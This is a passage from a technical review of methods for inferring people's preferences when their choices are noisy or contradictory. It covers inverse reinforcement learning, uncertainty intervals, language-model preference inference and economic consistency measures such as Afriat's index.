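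The method first estimates the score gap between every pair of items, then corrects the bias from borrowing. A variant of the bootstrap gives intervals that should contain all the relevant gaps at once, and these give an interval for an item's rank. For example, if four of the 40 items are clearly better than a video and ten are clearly worse, the video's rank is between 5 and 30.

In simulations, intervals designed to contain a user's true rank for an item 95% of the time did so in 99.4% to 100% of runs. But they were very wide, spanning an average of 82% of the number of items when there were 20 items and 54% when there were 40. In the 40-item simulations, each of the 780 simulated users answered about 624 comparisons, far more than most real people would. The intervals for the average preference of all users were narrower, at 31% of the number of items.

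Fan and colleagues also used viewing data from the video app Kuaishou. They treated how much of each video people watched as their true preference and simulated the comparisons, so the test used realistic tastes but not real choices. They describe the intervals as covering the true ranks, but for one user, the interval for the video in 33rd place is 34 to 38. One such miss is compatible with a 95% method. The theory also requires bounded scores, which excludes people who would always choose one item over another.

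### Ensembles and faster posteriors

An ensemble is a group of neural networks trained on the same task from different random starting points or on different samples of the data. If their outputs differ, the estimate is uncertain. Training five networks takes about five times as much computation as training one.

Agreement within an ensemble is harder to interpret than disagreement, because the networks can agree even when many different vectors explain the behaviour. Suppose we train five copies of DWPI on error-free commuters. For a commuter who always takes the taxi, all five output about 0.83, although w could be anything from 2/3 to 1. The spread of their outputs only measures how much the estimate depends on the training run, and more training can reduce that dependence. A network trained to output the 2.5% and 97.5% points of the distribution of w would capture the range better, giving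 roughly 0.675 and 0.99.

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to get a full posterior without the cost of sampling. Their method, QVIRL, trains one network to output a mean and a standard deviation for the Q-value of each action in each state, along with numbers that describe how these values vary together. Calculating rewards from Q-values is much easier than the reverse:

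reward = Q(this action) − γ × the average, over possible next states, of the best Q there

where γ is the discount factor. The method therefore never has to solve the task again for each candidate reward function. Training balances how well the Q-values explain the expert's actions against how far the implied rewards move from the prior. In exchange for speed, the method assumes that the uncertainty has a normal shape, and it has to approximate the "best Q" term.

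The researchers tested it on 100 random grids of 64 squares, with five short demonstrations on each. These grids are small enough for ValueWalk, a slower sampling method, to provide a reference posterior. The researchers also tested AVRIL, an earlier fast method that learns a distribution over rewards but only a single value for each Q.

| Method | True rewards inside 90% intervals | Return (random = 0, optimal = 100) |
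|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 89% | 75 |
| QVIRL | 90% | 71 |
| AVRIL | 52% | −22 |

AVRIL's intervals are far too narrow because it uses a single set of Q-values, which fixes one way of acting and so removes most of the uncertainty about the rewards. The simulated experts followed the Boltzmann model with β = 2, so the results show that QVIRL approximates a posterior well when the model of the expert is right. No reference posterior was available on larger tasks, including two Atari games. The baselines also include an ensemble, but it is not part of the comparison of intervals.

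### A range that covers the next choice

All the methods so far need a behavioural model. Lin, Delage and Chan (2024), in *Conformal Inverse Optimization*, avoid specifying how people's errors are distributed, but they get a different guarantee in return. In their setting, many people make choices, such as drivers choosing routes, and each acts on her own noisy perception of a shared set of true costs. The method has three steps:

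1. Split the recorded choices into two groups and estimate a vector from one group by any method.
2. For each choice in the other group, find the vector closest to the estimate that would make that choice optimal, and note how far away it is.
3. Sort these distances. For 95% coverage with N choices, take the distance at position 0.95 × (N + 1), rounded up, and keep every vector within that distance of the estimate.

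Lin and colleagues measure distance as an angle, but the method also works with differences in w. Suppose the estimate is 0.70 and the second group contains 18 taxi choices and one bus choice. The taxi is optimal at 0.70, so its distance is 0. The bus is optimal only up to w = 2/3, so its distance is 0.033. With N = 19, we take the 19th-smallest distance, 0.033, so the range is 0.67 to 0.73. With fewer than 19 choices, the method can't guarantee 95% coverage unless it keeps every vector.

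If the choices are independent draws from the same source and each is optimal under some vector, there is a probability of at least 95% that some vector in the range makes the next choice optimal. The range may still not contain the true vector. For example, if the commuter above has a true weight of w = 0.95 and makes occasional mistakes, the range of 0.67 to 0.73 can still cover 95% of her choices, because it contains a weight that makes a taxi optimal and a weight that makes a bus optimal.

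The method recommends the option whose worst result across the range is best. Lin and colleagues tested it on simulated data from 1,000 people, using two problems: planning routes and packing items within a budget. Compared with acting on a single estimate, it reduced the loss under the true costs by 20% to 30% for routes and by 40% to 57% for packing. Its recommendations were also closer to what people themselves thought best, which matters if drivers ignore routes they distrust.

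Results improved quickly as the requested coverage rose to about 50%, then levelled off or got slightly worse, because a wide range leads to overly cautious decisions. With only 160 recorded choices, there was no benefit, because splitting the data left too little for either step. Each recommendation took about half a second instead of a hundredth of a second.

### Checking the stated uncertainty

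An interval labelled 95% may contain the true preference vector much less than 95% of the time. To check this with a coverage test, we pick a true vector, simulate a person's choices from it, calculate the interval and note whether it contains the true vector. After many repetitions, about 95% of the intervals should contain it. With 100 simulated people, chance alone can move the result by four percentage points, so it is better to use a thousand or more.

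The result of a coverage test depends on how we simulate people. Suppose an algorithm assumes β = 1 and computes likelihood intervals from 20 trips. If we simulate commuters with w = 0.7 and β = 1, the intervals contain 0.7 in 93% of cases, close to the target, but this falls to 0.2% if the commuters have β = 10. The test detects errors in the calculation, such as AVRIL's narrow intervals, but not differences between simulated and real people. To find out how much those differences matter, we have to simulate people who break the algorithm's assumptions.

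With real people we don't know the true vector, but we can hide some of their choices, fit the model to the rest and see how well it predicts the hidden ones. It's best to score the predictions by the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual choice, because this penalises confident mistakes. In the Atari game Pong, QVIRL played about as well as IQ-Learn, which has no posterior, with average scores of 19.7 and 20.0. But QVIRL predicted hidden demonstrations better, with a log-likelihood of −2.1 compared with −12.4 for IQ-Learn (closer to zero is better). Part of this gap may come from the scoring, because only QVIRL's predictions average over uncertainty.

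Predicting hidden choices can't distinguish vectors that make the same predictions about those choices. For example, hidden taxi and bus trips can't distinguish the hurried commuter (w = 1, β = 1) from the careful one (w = 0.7, β = 10). The test is much stronger if the hidden choices come from a new set of options. Five hidden choices of a shared taxi over a private one have a probability of 97% under the careful model and 0.1% under the hurried one. But even this test can't detect a bias that affects every choice in the same way, such as always overrating speed.

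A low fitted β can also be a sign that the robot's list of possible objectives leaves out something the person cares about. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) considers a person who pushes a robot's arm down so that it carries cups close to the table, when the robot's list doesn't include distance from the table. If β is fixed, the robot has to interpret the push as evidence for one of the objectives on its list. Bobu and colleagues instead keep a joint posterior over preferences and β. If the push looks far from optimal under every available preference, the probability moves to low values of β, which lets the robot learn less from the push.

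A commuter who cares about something other than speed and cheapness can also have a low fitted β. If she takes a taxi when it rains and walks when it's dry, and does each equally often, β falls to 0, as it does when two people with opposite tastes share an account. A low β shows that the model doesn't explain her choices, but not whether she is careless or has an aim that the model leaves out.

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a system can also mistake a missing objective for slight noise, especially if its list of preferences is flexible enough to explain almost any single action. They suggest collecting more varied input, because a different vector might explain each action, but eventually no single vector will explain them all. A high β doesn't prove that the model is good either, as the case of the commuter who overrates speed showed.

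### Asking the most useful question

A system that tracks which preference vectors remain plausible can choose questions to narrow them down. If people never make mistakes, the best question divides the remaining vectors into two equally likely groups. For a commuter whose w lies between 2/3 and 1, this is a choice between two options that would be equally good if w were about 0.83. Five such questions, each halving the remaining range, reduce its width to about 0.01.

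With noisy answers, an even split isn't enough, because some of the unpredictability comes from the person. The usual measure is the expected information gain:

gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty about the answer if we knew w and β

Suppose we think the commuter is equally likely to be the hurried one or the careful one. A choice between taxi and bus has a gain of 0 bits, since both would choose in the same way. A choice between the private and the shared taxi has a gain of 0.50 bits, half of the 1 bit needed to tell which commuter it is. The record of 1,900 taxis and 100 buses left w between 0.71 and 0.99. If the commuter then chose the shared taxi over the private one five times, the interval would shrink to about 0.70 to 0.82.

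The second term in the formula is essential. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) tests an earlier rule that requests demonstrations wherever the expert's actions are hardest to predict. One of the test grids has a "jail" square that nobody can leave, where all actions are equally good. The expert acts at random there, so the rule keeps selecting the jail even though demonstrations there reveal nothing about the expert's preferences.

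The best question also depends on whether we want to know the weights or make good decisions. If a machine only has to choose between the private and the shared taxi, we just need to find out whether w is above 0.8. Asking whether w is 0.90 or 0.95 would improve the estimate without changing any booking. Bajgar and colleagues therefore propose one rule for seeking information about the rewards and another for seeking information about where the machine's current policy might be making serious mistakes.

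The rule about mistakes has a proven upper limit on the expected number of demonstrations it needs before the policy is "probably approximately correct", meaning that the policy's expected return is within ε of the best possible with a probability of at least 1 − δ. This is the first such guarantee for active IRL with an imperfect expert, but the limit is far too high to help in planning a study. For a grid with 100 squares, four actions, β = 4, a discount factor of 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, it is about 1.5 trillion demonstrations. In an experiment on a grid of that size, a version of the rule that gives more weight to the squares the policy visits was often able to reach the standard within 50 questions.

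The probability in the guarantee comes from the algorithm's own posterior, and the algorithm assumes β is known. If β is wrong, the algorithm may stop asking questions while its policy is still poor. An overconfident posterior has a similar effect. When Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues used posteriors to choose questions, QVIRL's posterior did nearly as well as ValueWalk's, but learning with AVRIL stalled after ten questions.

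### Acting before the answer is known

A machine often has to act while several vectors remain possible. It can then look for an option that is acceptable under all of them, but there is more than one way to define acceptable. For a commuter with w between 2/3 and 1 and all four options available:

| Option | Lowest possible utility | Largest possible loss compared with her best option |
|---|---|---|
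| A (private taxi) | 6.67 | 0.67 |
| B (bus) | 6.67 | 3 |
| C (walking) | 0 | 10 |
| D (shared taxi) | 7.33 | 1 |

Lin and colleagues' rule is to choose the option whose worst possible result is best, which here is the shared taxi. If the machine instead minimises the largest possible loss, it chooses the private taxi. If we accept any option that is never more than 1 unit worse than her best option, both taxis qualify, and the machine can book either without asking her.

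Worst-case rules ignore how probable each vector is, so one very improbable vector can determine the decision. A compromise is to maximise the average result over the worst 10% of the posterior, known as conditional value at risk. In the grid tests by Bajgar and colleagues, this made little difference. With QVIRL, the average over the worst 10% rose only from 49.0 to 49.7, well within the margin of error, while the return under the true rewards fell from 70.8 to 66.9. With ValueWalk's more accurate posterior, that average rose from 59.9 to 62.1, and the return under the true rewards stayed about the same. The rule depends on the tail of the posterior, which fast approximations are most likely to get wrong.

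## How well do language models infer the preferences of inconsistent users?

A language model can infer a person's preferences without a list of objectives or a formula for her mistakes. It reads a record of choices or a conversation and produces a description (such as "usually puts speed first"), a score for each option, or a set of weights. This helps when her wishes don't fit a short list, as when shopping for a shirt. But there is no explicit model of her behaviour to inspect. If our commuter takes 19 taxis and one bus, an algorithm with a known β treats the bus ride as a mistake, and β determines how much it affects the estimate. A language model might ignore the ride or infer that she has started to save money, and we have to test it to find out which.

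### Learning from a user's choices

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested eight language models as flight-booking assistants. In each of five rounds, the model saw three flights that differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It recommended one and then learned which the user chose. After each round, the researchers tested the model on 100 new sets of flights.

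The users in the main test are simulated. Each has a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of four features, so some like long or expensive flights, and each always takes the flight with the highest weighted sum. Leaving out the user who is indifferent to everything gives 5⁴ − 1 = 624 users. The language models are compared with the Bayesian Assistant, a program that starts with all 624 sets of weights equally likely and rules out those that don't fit the user's choices.

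| Assistant | Accuracy after one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 33% | 33% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| People (with 48 of the users) | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

Llama 3 70B, the best of the eight models, needed five rounds to match the Bayesian Assistant's accuracy after one. Gemma learned nothing from the choices, even when the researchers extended the test to 30 rounds or told it to reason step by step.

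Models make poor recommendations partly because they don't use what they have inferred. The researchers also asked Gemma to rate the user's preference for each feature from 1 to 5, and calculated the best flight from its ratings. That flight was the right choice 48% of the time, compared with 37% for Gemma's own recommendations. When they gave Gemma the Bayesian Assistant's conclusions about the user, its recommendations were right only 38% of the time. So a poor recommendation doesn't prove that a model has inferred the user's preferences incorrectly.

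Bayesian teaching means training a language model further on transcripts of the Bayesian Assistant, including its wrong guesses in the early rounds. It raised Gemma's accuracy after five rounds to 76%, while training on the user's actual choices raised it only to 61%, even though those choices are always the correct answers. Early in a conversation, there isn't enough evidence to determine the correct answer, but the Bayesian Assistant's guess reflects what can be inferred so far. Bayesian teaching also raised Gemma's accuracy from 54% to 73% on shopping for real products, a task for which nobody has a workable Bayesian program.

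### Users who make mistakes

In a further test, the simulated users sometimes picked a flight that wasn't their best option. Accuracy fell for every assistant as these mistakes became more common, but at error rates between 10% and 60%, the Bayesian-taught Gemma did better than the Bayesian Assistant it had learned from.

Qiu and colleagues take this as a sign that language models handle noise better than symbolic programs do. However, their symbolic program assumes that users choose without error, so a single mistake by a user can permanently rule out that user's true weights. At an error rate of 10%, 41% of users make at least one mistake in five rounds. A fairer comparison would use a Bayesian program with a noise model, but theirs did not.

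The researchers then recruited 500 people as users. Each person rated their own preferences for the four features and five times chose one of three flights. The researchers told participants to follow their ratings and required them to think for at least 30 seconds. Even so, people's choices matched their ratings only 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice.

The rating scale may account for some of this inconsistency. It converts every rating to a weight of size 0, 0.5 or 1, so a user cannot report that price matters more than twice as much as another feature she cares about. A user who cares five times as much about price could follow her preferences exactly and still seem inconsistent.

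With these human users, the original models did well from the start but did not improve as they saw more choices. Most people want cheap flights, so a model can do well by guessing what a typical customer wants. The researchers confirmed this with simulated users whose weights matched those stated by participants. Gemma's accuracy was about 60% for these simulated users, compared with 37% for the full set of users. It was less accurate for users whose weights were further from its initial guess, so people with unusual tastes would get the worst recommendations.

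The taught models did improve with each round, and they again beat the Bayesian Assistant. All the assistants scored lower than they had with simulated users, but accuracy with real people is hard to judge without knowing how predictable those people are. Even an algorithm given our commuter's exact weight (w = 0.7) and choice precision (β = 1) would predict her next trip correctly only 57% of the time.

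### Using the model's guess as a prior

If language models know what people typically want but are slow to learn from individual choices, we could use them only for a first guess at a person's preferences. In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) ask a language model questions such as how much a certain traveller would pay to save an hour. An answer of 30 francs means a minute is worth half a franc, which fixes the ratio between the weights on time and money. They centre a broad prior on the resulting weights and update it with Bayes' rule and the Boltzmann model as the person makes choices. This makes the behavioural model explicit again, and it allows for the person's mistakes.

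They tested this on seven datasets of real people's choices, with 100 test users from each. Six come from surveys with hypothetical options, and one records actual trips in London. The language model was Qwen3-32B with reasoning mode off. The table compares its prior with an uninformed prior, which is centred on zero for every weight.

| Choices | Accuracy with uninformed prior, before any choices | Accuracy with language model's prior | Lead once choices arrive |
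|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss intercity travel | 26% | 63% | 2 to 4 points at the end |
| London trips | 22% | 62% | Gone after one choice |
| Cars, United States | 34% | 52% | 2 to 4 points at the end |
| Cars, China | 36% | 44% | 1 to 3 points |
| Electric or petrol car | 49% | 54% | Gone after one choice |
| Beer | 35% | 48% | Gone after one choice |
| Credit cards | 51% | 63% | 2 to 4 points at the end |

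The largest leads are partly due to a weak baseline. In the Swiss and London data, the uninformed prior did worse than random choice because averaging over it favours options with extreme features.

Arcanjo and colleagues also tried in-context learning, in which the same language model reads the person's past choices in its prompt and predicts the next one directly. As choices came in, this method fell further behind the Bayesian method on four datasets (Swiss travel, both sets of car choices and beer), by up to 17 percentage points. On the other three, it learned about as fast but started lower, and it was never significantly better. Both methods used the same language model and the same choices, so the gap comes from how they update.

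Most of the prior's benefit came from general knowledge of the task. Personal details such as age and income helped a lot with London trips, where accuracy without them was 47%. But on four of the seven datasets, the prior was slightly more accurate without them. For US cars, for example, its accuracy was 57% without them and 52% with them. Measured by log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes, the prior helped about as much as data from 6 to 40 earlier users, so a small survey can replace it.

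The researchers set the width of the prior themselves because the language model's estimates of its own uncertainty were unusable. When they asked it for a plausible range for each answer, they had to widen the ranges about 16-fold before learning with that prior was as fast as with their own. They also tried asking the same question eight times and using the spread of the answers, but the resulting prior was still far too narrow.

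A narrow prior centred on the wrong value takes many observations to correct. Suppose a model's prior for our commuter's w has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.01, when the true value is 0.7 and β is 1. After 20 typical trips the estimate is only 0.51, and it takes about 500 trips to reach 0.6. With a prior standard deviation of 0.16, the estimate is 0.68 after 20 trips.

### Preferences in conversation

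A conversation can reveal preferences more directly than choices, if the model asks the right questions. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song et al., 2025) introduces a benchmark in which one language model plays a user with hidden preferences, another plays the assistant, and a third judges the result. In the question-answering task, the user has one to three hidden preferences, such as avoiding spicy food, and makes a request, such as for restaurant tips for Mumbai. The assistant can ask up to ten questions. After each reply it drafts an answer, and the conversation ends in success as soon as a draft satisfies every preference. The other tasks are the game Twenty Questions and writing a summary to suit the user.

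The four assistants were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Success rates ranged from 32% to 98%, depending on the task, the topic and the number of hidden preferences. In the Mumbai example, GPT-4o-mini asked about dietary restrictions in its third question. Qwen asked about them only in its fifth, after questions about Maharashtra's regional dishes and festivals.

These rates are probably higher than a real assistant would achieve, because the judge checks every draft and stops the conversation at the first good one. If each draft had a 10% chance of satisfying the user by luck, independently of the others, an assistant that learned nothing would succeed within ten turns 65% of the time. The simulated users also have fixed preferences and answer truthfully, so the benchmark tests whether a model can find out what a consistent person wants.

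*HyperTrace* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) handles the messier feedback of real users by keeping five competing descriptions of what the user wants, each with a weight. When the user picks one of several chatbot answers, a language model scores every answer once per description, assuming that description is true. The Boltzmann formula converts the scores into the probability of the user's choice under each description, and Bayes' rule uses these probabilities to update the weights.

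Suppose two descriptions start with equal weight, one saying that the user wants short answers and the other that she doesn't care about length. She picks the longer of two answers. Under the first description, the longer answer scores 2 and the shorter one 4, so the probability of her choice was 12%. Under the second, both score 3, so it was 50%. The first description therefore keeps 19% of the weight. If the model had used a scale twice as wide, with scores of 4 and 8, that description would have kept only 3%. The spread of the scores thus acts as β, and the method has no separate setting for how careful a particular user is.

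HyperTrace handles unreliable feedback mainly by filtering out turns that reveal little about lasting preferences, such as greetings or choices where one answer is simply better written. HyperTrace also stores long-term preferences separately from what the user wants in the current session, which helps when their aims change.

The researchers tested HyperTrace on records from 50 real people in the PRISM dataset and on 50 simulated users. After 20 turns, it predicted the real people's choices with 61% accuracy, compared with 54% for the best alternative, which keeps a running summary of the user. For simulated users, the figures were 38% and 30%. HyperTrace's filter skipped 49% of turns in PRISM, and without it accuracy fell to 51%, so treating every choice as evidence of a preference seems to make predictions substantially worse.

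HyperTrace's weights resemble posterior probabilities. Shen and colleagues evaluate its predictions, answers and final profile of the user, but these results don't show whether a description with a weight of 70% is right 70% of the time.

### When the model contradicts itself

Language models can add their own inconsistency to the user's. In *BED-LLM*, Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) studied models that ask questions to find the answer in Twenty Questions or learn a user's taste in films. They found that when a model relies only on the conversation history in its prompt, its guesses often contradict earlier answers. For instance, after learning that a person was born in the 20th century, it may still suggest someone from the 19th. The models also settled on a few possibilities too early. Both problems got worse as the conversation grew longer, even with GPT-4o.

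A language model's own probabilities may be inconsistent. Asking it to imagine a preference and then an answer gives different joint probabilities from asking for the answer first and then the preference, although Bayes' rule requires the two to agree.

Choudhury and colleagues therefore add a check. The model proposes a varied list of possibilities and estimates how probable the user's earlier answers would be under each one. The method drops any possibility that makes an earlier answer too improbable and treats the rest as equally likely. It then picks the question with the highest expected information gain. In Twenty Questions, the method raised the success rate by an average of 37 percentage points over letting the model choose its own questions. It also improved film recommendations.

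This method suits consistent users better than inconsistent ones. When our commuter's w could be 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, Bayes' rule gave these values probabilities of 2%, 21% and 77% after one taxi ride. With a cut-off of 5%, the filter would drop 0.3, because the ride is too improbable at that value, and give the other two 50% each. If her true w is 0.3 and she takes a taxi once, the filter permanently drops the correct value. A lower cut-off makes this less likely but keeps more guesses that contradict the record.

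Contradictions also appear when a model puts numbers on preferences. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a written description of someone's preferences and asked two kinds of question. In one, they asked for the most the person would pay for an item. In the other, they gave two items with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between the items.

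The two kinds of answer should agree. If the person would pay $400 for a flight that costs $300, and $500 for one that costs $350, the second flight leaves her $50 better off than the first. Its price could therefore rise by $50 before she became indifferent between the two. The researchers asked each model 300 such questions about flights, apartments and hotels, 15 times each, and averaged the answers to cancel out most of the random variation.

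The claim that a single set of dollar values explains all the answers could be rejected for every model. Answers to the two kinds of question differed significantly in 42% of comparisons for the most consistent model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and in 88% for the least consistent, Llama 3.3 70B. The figures were 85% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 83% for GPT-5.5. In 2% to 13% of comparisons, the answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite items, so what a machine buys would depend on which kind was used.

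After fitting the best possible values, the typical remaining error was 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, but 19% to 45% for hotels. Qwen had the largest error for hotels but a low rate of significant contradictions, probably because its answers varied more between calls, which makes a contradiction harder to prove.

The test assumes that a dollar is worth the same to a person whatever she buys. Someone with a fixed budget could break this rule without contradicting herself, so some of the failures may come from the formula rather than from inconsistent judgements. But many systems fit a single utility function to a language model's judgements, and they have the problem whichever the cause. Agentic-Priors also relies on a language model's dollar values, but the person's real choices can correct them. If a system keeps asking the model instead of the person, more answers will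 only increase its confidence in values that depend on how the questions were asked.

### Gaps in the evidence

The six studies differ in whose preferences they tested and in whether they compared the model's confidence with the truth:

| Study | Users | Could users be inconsistent? | Was confidence checked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | 624 simulated, 500 people | Yes, in the noise test and with people | Partly, by tracking the probability given to the true weights |
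| Arcanjo and colleagues | People, in seven datasets | Yes | Partly, by how well priors with the stated ranges learned |
| Tsaknakis and colleagues | Simulated | No | No |
| Shen and colleagues | 50 people, 50 simulated | Yes, the people | No |
| Choudhury and colleagues | Simulated | Not deliberately | Partly, against earlier answers |
| Ford and colleagues | None, only written descriptions | Not applicable | No, only agreement between answers |

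The largest gap is the lack of a test using simulated users who make realistic mistakes, to measure how often the ranges a language model states for their preference weights contain the true weights. The finding that stated ranges needed to be widened 16-fold suggests that current models would do badly. However, it comes from one model and one dataset, and it measures how fast learning proceeds from a prior rather than how often the ranges contain the true weights.

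The studies also tested a narrow range of mistakes. In the noise test with flights, users made mistakes at a fixed rate, whereas real people err more often when two options are close. None of the studies simulated a user with a systematic bias, such as the commuter who overrates speed. Language models might have an advantage with such users because they are trained on a great deal of text about how people go wrong, and may have learned some of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say inference needs. They can also use remarks such as "I always regret taking taxis", which a record of trips leaves out. Testing for this advantage would require users who show a known bias in their choices and sometimes talk about it.

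Some of the weak results may be out of date. The assistants in the flight and conversation tests date from 2024 and early 2025, and Agentic-Priors switched off its model's reasoning. The self-consistency test used newer models and still found contradictions in all of them, but it had no human comparison, and people also give different values for the same thing when the question changes. Ford and colleagues propose asking both kinds of question of the people whose preferences the model is supposed to describe. That would show which kind of question gets closer to what they want, and whether the models contradict themselves more than people do.

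## Is there a true preference when choices contradict each other?

A person's choices can contradict each other, just as the language models' price judgements did. One explanation is that the person has a complete preference but sometimes makes mistakes. Another is that she has no complete preference. What an algorithm should try to infer depends on which explanation is right.

### Measuring contradiction

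Suppose a woman buys drinks for her office. On Monday coffee costs $2 and tea costs $1, and she buys four coffees and one tea. On Tuesday coffee costs $1 and tea costs $2, and she buys one coffee and four teas. She spends $9 each day, although the other day's order would have cost only $6 at that day's prices.

If more of each drink is always better, no fixed preference can explain both orders. On Monday, she could also have bought one coffee and seven teas for $9, which is better than Tuesday's order. She bought four coffees and one tea instead, so she must prefer Monday's order to Tuesday's. But on Tuesday she could have bought seven coffees and one tea, which is better than Monday's order. She didn't, so she must also prefer Tuesday's order to Monday's.

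In 1972 the economist Sydney Afriat proposed an index of how serious such contradictions are. We pick a number e between 0 and 1, and count a purchase as evidence that she prefers it to an alternative only if

e × cost of the purchase ≥ cost of the alternative

with both costs at that day's prices. At e = 1, every alternative she could afford counts. As we lower e, we ignore alternatives that were only slightly cheaper, then those that were much cheaper, until no contradictions remain. Afriat's index is the highest e at which this happens. In the drinks example the contradiction lasts as long as 9e is more than 6, so the index is 6/9, or 0.67. If the two days gave different ratios, we would use the larger one, because removing either of the two rankings ends the contradiction.

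We can also measure the contradiction by how much a trader could earn from it. If he buys each order on the day it costs $6 and sells it to her on the day she pays $9, he keeps $6 of the $18 she spends.

With more purchases, contradictions can run through a chain, such as x over y, y over z and z over x. Afriat proved in 1967 that if a record contains no contradictions, some utility function explains every choice in it. That function can have almost any shape, so avoiding contradictions is a much weaker requirement than having a preference vector. No preference vector can exactly explain a record with contradictions, but a record without them may not fit one either. A person can also make serious mistakes without contradicting herself. The commuter who always counts speed at 2.5 times its value is consistent if she makes no random errors.

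### How consistent people are

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, measured the index in an experiment with 1,182 adults from a Dutch household panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided points between two accounts, and only the points in one account, chosen at random, counted. They were paid for one round, at €0.25 a point. The rate for trading points between the accounts changed every round, so each round was like a shopping trip with new prices.

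The average index was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove a person's contradictions. Simulated people who chose at random averaged 0.659. According to the appendix by Choi and colleagues, 23% of participants never contradicted themselves, and 45% scored above 0.95, a suggested threshold for being close enough to consistent. Most participants were therefore far more consistent than the random choosers, but for more than three quarters of participants, no utility function fits every choice.

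The index can only stay the same or fall as more choices are added, so scores are hard to compare between studies. In an earlier laboratory experiment, students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954 over 50 rounds, even though they had more opportunities to contradict themselves.

In the Dutch sample, older participants scored 5.1 percentage points lower than younger ones. The gap was 3.3 points between people with low and high incomes, 2.6 between those with less and more education, and 2.4 between women and men. Choi and colleagues also found that, among people who managed their household's finances, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15% to 19% more household wealth, after allowing for income, education and occupation. The relation hardly changed when they added measures of risk attitudes and conscientiousness.

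They take this as evidence that the index reflects a general ability to make good decisions. If so, many contradictions are errors, which would support searching for a true preference behind them. But a correlation with wealth can't show that consistency makes people richer. A different experiment also measured how often 624 of the participants chose at random. The correlation between that measure and consistency was only 0.18, which is low if both are meant to measure the same ability.

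A high score can also result from a simple rule. Someone who divides the points equally every time, without looking at the rate, gets a perfect score of 1. So does someone who puts everything in the same account every time, even when the other account offers more points with the same chance of paying out. To detect the second rule, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each person's choices, with the accounts swapped. Swapping the accounts shouldn't matter to someone who cares only about the money, since both are equally likely to pay. With the mirrored choices included, the average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

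### Contradiction or the wrong formula?

A preference vector may fit someone's choices badly because she contradicts herself or because her preferences don't take the form of a weighted sum. Halevy, Persitz and Zrill (2018), in *Parametric Recoverability of Preferences*, separate the two. For each purchase, they calculate the smallest amount of money that would have given the person the same utility according to the formula. Anything she spent beyond that counts as waste. Then

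total waste = waste under the best possible utility function + extra waste from the chosen formula

where the first part measures inconsistency and the second measures misspecification.

For the drinks, the best-fitting weighted sum gives coffee and tea equal weight. By that formula, Monday's five drinks are worth the same as five teas, which would have cost $5 instead of $9, so 44% of her spending was wasted. The same is true on Tuesday. Afriat's index is 0.67, so 33 of those percentage points come from the contradiction, and no formula could remove them. The other 11 arise because a weighted sum predicts that she will buy only the cheaper drink.

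Halevy and colleagues fitted a standard formula for choices under risk to data from an earlier experiment with two accounts. One person never contradicted himself, yet the formula implied that he typically wasted 13% of his budget. Another contradicted himself, but his total waste was under 6%, about half of it due to inconsistency. So a bad fit is poor evidence that someone lacks stable preferences, and someone whose choices fit the formula fairly well may still contradict himself.

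They also tested whether choosing parameters to minimise this waste predicts choices better than the usual method, which minimises the distance between actual and predicted choices. Each of 203 students made 22 choices from budgets, then nine choices between two options that a program chose so that the methods' predictions differed. The new method was right 54% of the time and the usual one 46%, a difference too large to be chance but small in practice.

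Two choices can contradict each other and both be sensible, with no error by the chooser and no fault in the formula. This would be true if the woman buying drinks had tea-drinking visitors on Tuesday. *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data* (Liang, 2016) studies when an analyst can tell choice errors from several preferences, which is the mixture problem again.

### Is there a true preference beneath the errors?

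Many behavioural economists treat contradictory choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) describe and criticise this approach in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. In the version by Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularised "nudges", a person's true preferences are those she would act on with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

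Purification, which means correcting choices for mistakes to find the true preference, sometimes works well. If two energy suppliers sell the same product and a customer picks the more expensive tariff because the prices are confusing, almost everyone would agree that she made a mistake. In other cases, there is no clear standard for deciding which choice is the mistake. In a 1990 experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, some students chose between a mug and various sums of money, while others were given the mug and could sell it back. The median value was $3.12 in the first group and $7.12 in the second. Already owning a mug seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as much, but this doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

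A travel app can create the same difficulty through the order in which it lists options. Suppose a commuter always takes whichever of the taxi and the bus the app lists first. An algorithm that assumes β = 1 and ignores the order infers a weight w of 0.91 if the app lists the taxi first on 90% of days, and 0.42 if the app lists the bus first on 90% of days.

To remove the effect of order from her choices, we could assume that coming first adds b units to an option's felt utility. Without this bonus, the taxi is 9w − 6 units better than the bus. Since she always chooses the option that comes first, this gap can't be larger than b in either direction, so w is between (6 − b) ÷ 9 and (6 + b) ÷ 9. With b = 1, the range is 0.56 to 0.78, and with b = 2 it is 0.44 to 0.89. We can't work out b from her choices, and even if we knew it, the range would include weights that favour the taxi and weights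 that favour the bus.

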